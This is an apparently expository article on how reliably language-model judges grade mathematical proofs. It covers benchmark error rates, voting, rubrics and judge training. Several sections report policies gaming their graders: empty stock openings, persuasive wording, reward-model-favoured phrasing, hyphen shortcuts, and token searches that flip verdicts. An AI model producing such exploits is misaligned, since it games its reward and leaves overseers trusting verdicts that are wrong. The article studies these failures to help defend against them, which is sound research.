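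Judges were too lenient in some subjects and too harsh in others. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, Grok 4 scored 0.15 below the experts and DeepSeek-V3 0.14 below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept unstated steps in a standard contour integral but the judges penalize them, and that a combinatorial argument can look rigorous while containing a serious error.

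The difference between combinatorics and complex analysis may partly reflect how many flawed proofs there were to overscore. Experts passed only 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's combinatorics proofs and 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's, whereas the leading solvers made few mistakes in complex analysis, and a perfect proof can't be scored too high. A judge equally prone to overscoring flawed proofs in both subjects would therefore still give more inflated scores in combinatorics.

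To test whether vague instructions explain the judge's grading errors, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro two different rubrics. The expert rubric asks whether the proof is sound and allows standard graduate theorems. The stricter course rubric takes off points when a proof uses advanced theorems without deriving them. The judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course rubric, and the average gap between the scores was 0.13 and 0.14, respectively. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model's grading habits override its instructions.

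That seems right, but the finding is narrow. The human experts graded with the expert rubric only, so the grades of a judge that followed the course rubric perfectly should have moved away from theirs. The test shows that GPT-5.2 Pro's grades hardly changed when the standard did, but it leaves open whether a more specific instruction, such as a warning about a particular error, would also fail.

Presentation affects some judges' scores. In the conference version of their paper, Gonzalez and colleagues report that scores from Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max rose with the density of LaTeX in the proof. The survey by Gupta and Joshi lists much cruder tricks that earn a pass. It also finds that judges lean towards accepting responses on easier material. On the MATH-500 problems, one LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of right ones. One exception is the reward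 model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

### Proofs that fooled the judges

One QEDBench problem concerned the numbers a + b√5, where a and b are rational. An automorphism φ of these numbers rearranges them while preserving addition and multiplication. The solver needed to show that φ leaves every rational number unchanged.

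Since φ preserves addition and φ(1) = 1, we get φ(n) = n for every positive whole number n by writing n as a sum of 1s. Preservation of addition also gives φ(0) = 0 and φ(−n) = −n. For a fraction q = m/n, n·φ(q) = φ(nq) = φ(m) = m, so φ(q) = m/n = q.

The solver, o3-deep-research, wrote instead that φ fixes every rational number "by extension", and supported this with the equation φ(q) = q, which only restates the claim. The expert called this a deep logical flaw and gave the proof 0.5. All seven judges missed it, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 were among those that gave full marks.

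The claim is true and standard in algebra textbooks, which probably helped the circular argument pass. Each line agrees with known mathematics, so a reader can find the flaw only by checking what each line depends on. Another expert might have been more lenient, since the rubric allows steps that are trivial to a specialist, but no judge raised the issue.

In another problem, about networks in which every vertex has d neighbours, a solver needed to bound the number of connected sets of vertices. It used the lemma N_L(v) ≤ d(d − 1)^(L−1), which the expert noted is false and is the main step of the proof. Suppose N_L(v) is the number of connected sets of L vertices that include v. If d = 2, the network can be one long ring, and the formula gives 2 for every L, but the ring has L such sets because v can be in any position in a run of L neighbouring vertices. The formula counts routes leading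 away from v, so it misses sets that extend from v in more than one direction.

This solution was also incomplete, and the judges took off points only for that. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each gave it 0.75, and Claude described its mathematical framework as correct. GPT-5.2 Pro gave it 0.5 because the proof stopped mid-argument. All three scores are below the pass mark, so QEDBench's error rates count them as correct rejections. If the solver had finished the proof using the same false lemma, the judges might have found no fault with it.

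Some judges gave credit to answers with almost no content. One answer consisted of a restated theorem and an unfinished sentence about proving the two directions separately. It deserved zero by the experts' standard, but five judges gave it between 0.5 and 0.75.

Judges also accepted assumptions that were not in the problem. One problem asked for a proof that any cut in a graph (the set of edges between one group of vertices and the rest) is a disjoint union of minimal cuts. The theorem also covers infinite graphs, but GPT-5 Pro's solution assumed a finite graph to ensure that its construction ended. The expert took off points, while GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro gave full marks. GPT-5.2 Pro's explanation described the finite setting as exactly what the proof needed. These explanations may not show how the judges reached their scores, because each judge gave its score first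 and explained it only after a second prompt.

### Judges released in 2026

*AdvancedMathBench* tested eleven newer judges on 888 proofs written by language models, at levels from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. Experts had read every proof to the end and marked its first fatal error and any minor ones. The judges graded the proofs without a reference solution. The table gives the results for seven of the judges.

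| Judge | Correct proofs rejected | Flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21.1% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% |

The judges that passed the fewest flawed proofs also rejected many correct ones. When GPT-5.5 rejected a correct proof, it was nearly always being too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a real error. The flawed proofs it passed mostly had faulty reasoning (66.1%) or faulty structure (22.3%), such as an incomplete argument.

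The team selected proofs on which repeated runs of a smaller model disagreed, so these rates exclude easy cases and are not estimates for ordinary proofs. It also counted a proof as correct only if the experts found no errors, so some of the flawed proofs that judges passed may have needed only a small repair.

A second score measures whether the judge rejected a proof for the right reason. Another model compares the judge's explanation with the experts' notes and gives full credit if they match, partial credit if they match in part, and none if the verdict is wrong. On flawed proofs, GPT-5.5's score fell from 73.3 to 55.1 when its reasons counted. The overall score is the harmonic mean of a judge's scores on correct and flawed proofs, and the best was DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 65.1 out of 100. That score is rather generous, because a judge still gets half credit for rejecting a flawed proof for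 a completely different reason.

One of the 888 proofs makes a mistake closely related to solution A's. The task was to show that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The proof uses calculus to show that a shortest curve must have the same curvature everywhere and is therefore a circle. It then concludes that the circle is shortest, without showing that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number, because any other number n is smaller than n² and so can't be the largest. The experts marked the proof's last step as a fatal error and a wrong sign convention earlier on as a minor one.

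Models that write good proofs are not always good judges. On 31 problems that the benchmark used for both writing and judging, the rank correlation between a model's proof-writing score and its overall judging score was only 0.21. Better writers rejected more flawed proofs (correlation 0.78), but they also tended to reject more correct ones.

Several judges together can do better than one, but they still pass wrong proofs. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three cheap models 1,000 olympiad proofs along with a reference proof and a rubric. When all three had to agree on a pass, 85.5% of the passed proofs were correct. This was the highest precision of any voting rule, but about one in seven passed proofs was still wrong. A majority vote passed more of the correct proofs (91.2%) but also more wrong ones.

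Voting helps less when the proofs are too hard for the judge. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, simulated this by giving hard proofs to deliberately weak judges. They required each judge to reject no more than 5% of the correct proofs, as a mathematician might to avoid losing a rare discovery. On problems from the Putnam competition, a single run of gpt-oss-120b could meet this condition only by passing every proof. Sixteen votes, with a suitable threshold, rejected 38.4% of the wrong proofs. On research-level problems, they rejected 35.9%, and past a certain number, further votes added little. The test sets were small. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the Putnam set had 58 invalid and 50 valid solutions, and the research-level set had 59 and 35.

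*TCSAlgBench* offers more encouraging evidence. One of the benchmark's authors checked ten research-level proofs that its panel of GPT-5.5 judges had accepted, and all ten were correct. Ten is too few to settle much, since even if a quarter of the proofs the panel accepted were wrong, a sample of ten would contain no wrong ones about 6% of the time. But the result shows that a strong judge can be right most of the time when grading a strong solver's work.

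### How much a pass is worth

How likely a passed proof is to be correct depends on the judge's error rates and on the share of submitted proofs that are correct. Of 1,000 proofs like those in QEDBench, 677 would be good and 323 bad. GPT-5.2 Pro would pass 741 of them, including about 618 of the good ones (91%) and 123 of the bad ones (38.0%). About 17% of the proofs it passed (123/741) would therefore be wrong, roughly half the 32.3% for a judge that passed everything.

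Now give the same judge 1,000 proofs of which only 100 are correct. It passes 91 of the correct proofs and 38.0% of the 900 wrong ones, which is 342. Of the 433 proofs it passes, about 79% are wrong. In general, if p is the share of submitted proofs that are correct, f is the judge's false-positive rate and s is the share of correct proofs it passes, then

share of passed proofs that are wrong = (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + ps].

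For half of the passes to be right when p is 10%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 38% to about 10%.

This calculation assumes that QEDBench's error rates also hold for the harder problems, but the true rates could be higher or lower. Errors in research-level proofs may be subtler than errors in coursework, which would raise the false-positive rate. But when most attempts fail, many may fail so badly that any judge would notice, which would lower it.

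In research, the share of correct proofs can be lower than 10%. The research group Epoch AI gave five AI systems the same set of open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other four systems solved none. If a model submitted a proof for every problem and 3% were correct, about 93% of the proofs that passed would be wrong, assuming the same error rates.

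A false theorem is the extreme case because every proof of it is wrong, so a judge is always mistaken to pass one. Language models do write such proofs. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues built a benchmark called BrokenMath by altering recent competition problems so that the statements were false but still plausible. GPT-5, the best model they tested, accepted the false statement and tried to prove it 29% of the time. The judging instructions in *TCSAlgBench*, adapted partly from BrokenMath, include a check for false premises.

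Nie and colleagues use the same quantities to calculate how many proofs experts have to read. For each correct proof that reaches them, experts read 1 + (1 − p)f/(ps) proofs on average. With GPT-5.2 Pro as the filter, this is 1.2 proofs in the QEDBench setting, 4.7 when 10% of submissions are correct, and between 14 and 15 when 3% are correct.

### Judges on open research problems

Google DeepMind used an LLM judge in this way in December 2025, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, attempted all 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Its built-in verifier, which reads proofs written in ordinary language, kept 212 responses as potentially correct.

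Mathematicians then graded the 212 and found 12 too ambiguous to mark. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had intended. The other 50 relied on a faulty or misread problem statement, which often made the problem trivial. Formal checkers don't catch that kind of error either. For eight of the 13, the literature already contained a solution, and the other five seemed to be new.

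These numbers imply that the verifier's false-positive rate was at least about 22%. If we count each problem as one attempt, leave out the ambiguous ones and assume that every response the verifier discarded was wrong, then 63 of 688 attempts (about 9%) were technically correct, and the verifier passed 137 of the 625 wrong ones. Any correct proofs among the discarded responses would make the false-positive rate higher. Even if the true rate was close to 22%, and therefore well below GPT-5.2 Pro's 38%, more than two thirds of the gradable responses that the verifier kept were fundamentally flawed.

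The verifier was still useful because it removed more than two thirds of the responses to the 700 problems. The team says it could not have evaluated all of the responses by hand.

Aletheia did much better on FirstProof, a set of ten research-level lemmas that mathematicians had proved but not yet published. According to the technology news site InfoQ (2026), it declined four problems, and expert evaluators judged its solutions to the other six publishable after minor revisions. Declining a problem avoids misleading the reader with a wrong proof that looks finished. The problems were also more clearly specified, because each came from mathematicians who already had a proof and knew what the statement meant. Ten problems are too few to estimate an error rate.

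*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two of Aletheia's proofs for FirstProof Problem 7, one valid and one with a well-hidden fatal error about multiplicity. GPT-5.4 struggled to give a precise refutation of the invalid proof, partly because counterexamples are hard to find online.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the second round of the project, in which about 30 specialists refereed 39 proofs from four AI systems as they would for a journal. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that needed minor revisions at most. But the referees repeatedly found that the proofs treated routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing papers that did not contain the result. One proof in discrete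 probability relied on a comparison lemma that it presented as a consequence of the literature. The cited sources did not seem to contain the lemma, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it. A judge that gives every paragraph equal weight would find most of such a proof sound.

Nie and colleagues also looked for errors in 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its field. Their system, running on leading commercial models, first proposes possible errors and then checks each one. It found nontrivial mistakes in every paper. OpenAI's internal models had overlooked these mistakes, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected, but a judge that passed the papers would have accepted proofs that were wrong as written.

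The newest models miss errors of this kind too. The same system found a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed it.

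## Why judges accept, and what training them to find errors achieves

A judge may pass a wrong proof because the mistake is hard to find, as in the early proof of the Manin constant conjecture. But judges have also passed responses that contain no mathematics, and several experiments have isolated the reasons.

### Responses with no content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The team was training a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using a Qwen model about ten times as large to judge its responses. The judge was given each question, a reference answer and the response, and its task was to check whether the response's final answer matched the reference, which is much easier than reading a proof. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The team then tested the trained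 model on 5,000 other questions. In 94.26% of cases it wrote the same two-word opening and stopped, and most of its other outputs said only that it would solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs correct.

The team then sent a range of judges ten responses of this kind, including punctuation marks and stock openings in four languages. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. The questions came from five collections, three of them mathematical. The table gives each judge's average false-positive rate and its highest rate for any combination of response and collection.

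| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained by the team | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did far worse than the 7-billion one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own. Given the example problem and a response consisting of a colon, such a judge would work out 1152, find that it matches the reference, and accept the response. The team tested this by removing the question from the prompt, so the judge had nothing to solve. The large Qwen model's false-positive rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on the MATH problems and from 87.6% to zero on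 GSM8K. On a collection of general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete.

Asking the judge to reason before answering and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. The combination lowered the large Qwen model's average rate to 50.9% but raised the small one's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Retraining worked much better. The team took 20,000 model-written solutions, cut each one off after its first sentence, labelled the fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary graded examples. The resulting judge accepted almost none of the empty responses and agreed with human graders about as well as before. However, an earlier judge that other researchers had trained on the ordinary examples alone already accepted only 1.1% of the empty responses on average. Most of the improvement over the original small Qwen model therefore came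 from training on the ordinary examples.

A retrained judge may still have weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Li and colleagues, who searched judges' own likely outputs for tokens that flip a verdict. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, the best tokens pushed the false-positive rate above 90%, though that is an upper bound. More natural-looking additions succeeded 27.5% to 58% of the time on judges built from Llama models and at most 23% on those built from Qwen and Gemma. After Li and colleagues hardened their judges against the tokens already found, a new search turned up others that still worked 8.75% to 31% of the time.

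### Persuasive wording and preferred phrasing

A program can screen out empty responses by rejecting anything too short to be a solution, but wording that influences the judge inside a full-length solution is harder to deal with. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested seven persuasion strategies inspired by Aristotle's rhetoric by adding persuasive language to flawed solutions without changing the mathematics, so any change in the score had to come from the wording. The judges often gave the persuasive versions higher scores, and every judge was vulnerable. When a judge compared two solutions, persuasion could reverse a correct ranking. Combining strategies made the effect stronger.

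Models don't normally include appeals to the grader in their proofs, so these results are probably weak evidence of error rates on ordinary proofs. They matter more in training, where a persuasive phrase that a policy happens to produce would raise its reward.

Training can also exploit preferences that ordinary tests don't reveal. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studied process reward models, which score a solution step by step, from the Skywork and Qwen families. Phrasing seemed not to matter at first, since rewording ordinary solutions without changing their content lowered the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by only 0.01 for the Qwen model and 0.02 for a Skywork model. The models were less dependable about content. Adding an unsupported assumption lowered the average score by 0.78 for the Qwen model but by only 0.15 for the Skywork model.

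The team then trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME problems, using a small Skywork model as the only source of reward. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never rose above 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems. The average score on these problems was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain (43%) depended on the exact phrasing.

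Rewording itself can't easily explain such a large drop, because it barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions, although the team ran that earlier test on a bigger Skywork model. The policy had apparently learned to use phrases that the reward model overrated. The other 57% of the gain survived rewording, and Tiwari and colleagues attribute it to content. But so few answers were right that most of that content must have been wrong, so more than 43% of the gain was undeserved.

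Training against the Qwen model failed in a different way. That model looks for the first wrong step, and a solution gets the score of its worst step. Within 100 updates, the policy was responding to every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no error, so it received the maximum reward of 1.0, and accuracy fell to zero. The Qwen model had earlier resisted an attack that used an optimiser to search for token sequences that would raise its score, but this resistance didn't predict how it would hold up in training.

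Both training runs used a very weak policy that could solve hardly any AIME problems. Because it could rarely earn a reward with a correct solution, training favored exploits more than it would have with a stronger model.

### Better solvers make less visible mistakes

A stronger policy raises a different difficulty. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve the same problems and then judge one another's solutions without a reference answer. They counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. They measured error detection mainly by the true-negative rate, the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects (1 minus the false-positive rate).

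When judging mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer, so the difference wasn't just due to the stronger model failing on harder problems.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kind of mistake each model makes. Weak models contradict themselves or make calculation errors, which a judge can notice without understanding the whole argument. Strong models more often make one mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. When the team used another language model to classify the errors, it found fewer surface errors in stronger models' solutions. Solution B, for example, is wrong even though its calculus is faultless.

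The judge and the stronger solver in this example both come from the Qwen family, so shared misconceptions may explain part of the pattern, but they can't explain all of it, because nearly all the judges showed it. Errors in the answer keys may also exaggerate the pattern. When a key is wrong, a correct solution is marked wrong, and a judge that accepts it appears to have made a mistake. Such cases make up a larger share of a stronger model's apparent errors, because it makes fewer real ones.

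The finding means that a judge's error rate on last year's solutions may understate its error rate on solutions from this year's model. Even within a single training run, the policy may improve enough to make its errors harder to catch, though Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

### Why more judges add so little

Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much mistakes differed among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people labelled each pair, and their most common choice counted as the right answer.

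Kohli recorded which questions each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every two judges. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's error tells us nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always fail together. If k judges have an average correlation φ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives

effective number of votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 9/4.128, or 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

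The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one. Even a unanimous verdict was wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the highest correlation (0.603) was between Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

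If two judges each passed 38% of wrong proofs, as GPT-5.2 Pro did in QEDBench, and their errors were independent, both would pass a given wrong proof with probability 0.38², or about 14%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.391, the probability would be 0.38² + 0.391 × 0.38 × 0.62, or about 24%.

It is uncertain whether the correlation is that high for proofs. Many of Kohli's sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a judge's answer may be defensible even when it differs from the majority of a hundred people. But the number of effective votes was just as low (1.99) on a second task, choosing the better of two responses, where the right answers were fixed in advance. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) also gives some direct evidence from mathematics. Averaging the scores of different judges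 to pick the best of eight proofs generally did no better than using the best single judge. Voting can still help, since requiring a unanimous pass improved precision in Grayzel's experiment with three cheap judges.

### The wording of the prompt, and the luck of the draw

Switching rubrics hardly changed GPT-5.2 Pro's grades in QEDBench, but instructions about how to read a proof can matter much more. Mahdavi and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model judge 204 competition proofs, few of them correct, and took the majority of five verdicts on each. With a general-purpose prompt, the model passed nearly all the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it passed were correct. With a strict prompt that another group had written for olympiad proofs, 58% of the proofs it passed were correct, and it still passed 87% of the correct ones.

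The strict prompt isn't better for every model. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tested it on six newer models in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026). It cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because the model began to reject many correct proofs. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so guessing gives 50%.) Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working strictly step by step may miss a later part of the proof that settles an earlier doubt.

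A judge can also give different verdicts on the same proof when the prompt stays the same. Naik and colleagues ran each judge three times on every proof and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. On this measure, small open models were up to about 25% less consistent than frontier models. All the models were more consistent at higher reasoning effort.

When a judge's verdicts are inconsistent, a wrong proof can pass through repeated submission. If a judge passes a particular wrong proof 30% of the time, someone who submits it three times and keeps the best result has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of getting it passed. A developer can lower that to about 22% by fixing the number of verdicts at three in advance and requiring a majority. A majority vote doesn't protect against a wrong proof that the judge passes on most readings.

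### Training a judge on graded proofs

Mahdavi and colleagues also tried to improve the judge. They used GRPO to train the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,000 graded proofs from *The Open Proof Corpus*, giving it a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the human label and 0 otherwise.

Training looked like a clear success on the 204 competition proofs. With the team's default prompt, the share of passed proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%, and the judge still passed about 95% of all correct proofs. Training also made the results more similar across prompts.

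To see whether the judge had become better at mathematics, the team gave it solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions had the right answer. Since a valid argument can't end in a wrong answer, a judge that reads arguments better should pass a larger proportion of right answers. But that proportion rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, within the random variation between runs.

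The judge had instead become much stricter. Based on the reported figures, the untrained judge passed about 67% of solutions with right answers and 44% of those with wrong answers. After training, it passed about 17% and 10%. Some of the solutions with right answers that it now rejected probably did have faulty arguments, but it was barely better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that training mainly made the judge better calibrated and taught it to recognise the style of bad proofs, such as missing justifications. Their prompt experiment supports this. Without any training, the strict olympiad prompt produced almost the same results. On the competition proofs, 58% of the proofs it passed were correct, compared with 54% after training. On the hard numerical problems, it passed about 16% of the right answers, compared with 17% after training. The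 training therefore probably didn't teach the model much mathematics.

Better calibration is still useful. When few proofs are correct, a judge that accepts nearly all of them is a poor filter, and the trained judge was a much better one. But its strictness depends on the proofs it was trained on, and a policy may be able to imitate the style that the judge tends to accept.

The training data can encourage this. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule for grading proofs in the *Open Proof Corpus* without reading any mathematics. It accepted a proof if the text contained three hyphens in a row and the problem did not contain the word "triangle", and rejected all others. It was right on 65% of the corpus's test proofs, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule worked because language models wrote many bad geometry proofs, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others,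 often separated sections with hyphens. A small network given numerical summaries of the text reached 75%. A judge trained on such labels could earn much of its reward by learning these patterns, and a policy trained against that judge could then earn a reward by adding hyphens.

The labels also contain errors. The human graders were right an estimated 90.4% of the time, and the open model gpt-oss-120b already agreed with their labels on 87.7% of the test proofs. The team concluded that the corpus was too noisy to train a model that strong, and used it to train only the weaker Qwen model.

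### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the checking of reported faults

A judge rewarded for the right verdict can also earn that reward by rejecting a flawed proof for an invented reason. Suppose it rejects solution B because "the derivative is wrong". The derivative is correct, but the solution deserves rejection, so the judge gets the full reward for a false criticism. DeepSeek designed the training method for DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing model it released in November 2025, to prevent this.

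DeepSeek began with proofs that experts had scored as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fatally flawed). A model called the verifier read each proof, listed its problems and gave it a score. If the verifier followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's. This stage resembled the training in Mahdavi and colleagues' experiment and did not penalize the verifier for inventing faults.

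Next, experts graded the verifier's written analyses, and DeepSeek used those grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, then decides whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's score, without grading the proof from scratch.

DeepSeek then trained the verifier further, multiplying the reward for an accurate score by the meta-verifier's grade. The verifier would now earn little or nothing for the false remark about solution B's derivative, even with the right score of 0. It would earn the full reward only if its analysis included the fact that the problem isn't symmetric in x and y. According to DeepSeek, the meta-verifier's grades for the analyses rose, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

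DeepSeek used the finished verifier to reward a proof writer during training. The proof writer also had to assess its own work, and it got a higher reward for reporting a fault than for claiming that a faulty proof was correct. As the writer improved and its errors became harder for people to find, DeepSeek automated the labelling of new proofs. The verifier read each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. If enough checks confirmed a fault, the proof got a low score. If no reading found a genuine fault, the proof was labelled correct.

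The method handles false reports of errors well, which *AdvancedMathBench* found to be a problem even for strong judges such as GPT-5.5. It does less about errors that the verifier misses, because the meta-verifier only examines faults that the verifier has reported. In the early stages, the expert's score still penalises these misses. In the automated stage, if every reading misses an error, the proof is labelled "correct" and the next verifier is trained on that label. Repeated readings by one model will also probably miss more of the same errors than readings by the different models on Kohli's panel.

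### Is checking easier than proving?

The case for LLM judges rests on a widespread belief that checking a solution is easier than finding one. This is plainly true for some problems. Zhou and colleagues mention factoring, where finding the prime factors of a large number can take enormous effort but checking them takes one multiplication. The AM-GM proof of the example problem is also easier to follow than to invent. But a written proof differs from a list of factors because its error may be an omission, as in solution A.

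Zhou and colleagues found that a good judge can make up for a weaker solver. When GPT-4o filtered solutions to fairly easy problems, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model came within 2.5 points of the accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter version with the same filter. The gap was 10.3 points without it. But how well a model judged was closely tied to how well it solved problems, especially those of medium difficulty. On hard mathematical problems, the judges' balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% even as their solving ability increased. The judges often wrote their own solution and compared it with the one they were judging. In 39.1% of the cases where they rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake.

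The models in that study are old, and newer judges give more reason for optimism. Naik and colleagues tested two frontier models from early 2026, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a narrow gap given how much the models differ in size. Nearly all of the gap came from false positives. The smaller models' false-positive rate was on average 13.3 points higher than the frontier models', while their false-negative rates differed by only 1.1 points.

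The team found two notable patterns in the small models' mistakes. Sometimes the judge paraphrased the flawed step and declared it valid. At other times it identified a missing justification, supplied one itself, and gave the proof credit for it. The second pattern would be enough to get solution A passed, since a capable judge can easily fill in the missing argument.

One of the team's remedies makes use of this habit by asking the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Naik and colleagues had an AI coding agent search for more prompts, each directing the judge to a particular kind of weakness, such as false lemmas or faulty chains of inference. For nearly all of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of the 12 prompts led gpt-oss-120b to the actual error. With the strictest single prompt, it found only 108 of the errors. This suggests that the model often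 missed errors it was able to find because it did not look in the right place. The combined count is generous, however, because a judge that raises enough objections will eventually raise the right one, and with some of these prompts the model rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

For practical use, the team therefore looked for a combination that also accepted correct proofs. The final version collects 12 verdicts, five from a general prompt and seven from specialised ones, and passes a proof if at least eight are positive. On one of the three test sets, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%, which put the model on a par with the frontier judges. This is compatible with Kohli's result, because Kohli gave every judge the same task, even when the wording varied. Naik and colleagues gave one model several different tasks, and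 some pairs of their prompts disagreed on about half of the proofs.

The combination requires 12 calls per proof, and the team tried it only on the open models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro might also improve with it, so it is unclear whether small judges would still match them.

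## Rubric graders and partial credit

A judge that gives one overall verdict has to decide which parts of a proof matter and how much. A rubric specifies this in advance.

### From criteria to a reward

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, divide the usual weighted sum of marks by the total of the positive weights. If criterion j has weight w_j, and the judge's mark g_j is 1 when the criterion describes the response and 0 otherwise, the reward is

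R = (sum of w_j g_j over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights).

A response that meets every positive criterion and none of the negative ones scores 1. Serious faults can push the score below 0.

To see what this does to a gap in a proof, suppose that the model makes a third attempt at the example problem and hands in this (solution C):

> Set a = 3x, b = 4y and c = 72 − 3x − 4y, so that a + b + c = 72 and the expression equals abc/12. When the three factors are equal, each is 24 and the expression equals 1152. I could not prove that no other point gives more, so I have shown only that the maximum is at least 1152.

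The table applies the seven-point marking scheme sketched earlier to all three solutions, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes.

| Criterion | Points | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the expression as abc/12 with a + b + c = 72 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Proves that abc cannot exceed 24³ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds that equal factors are all 24 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
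| States that the maximum is 1152 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7** | **4** | **0** | **3** |

Solutions A and C contain the same mathematics and are missing the same proof, but A gets an extra point for stating an unjustified answer.

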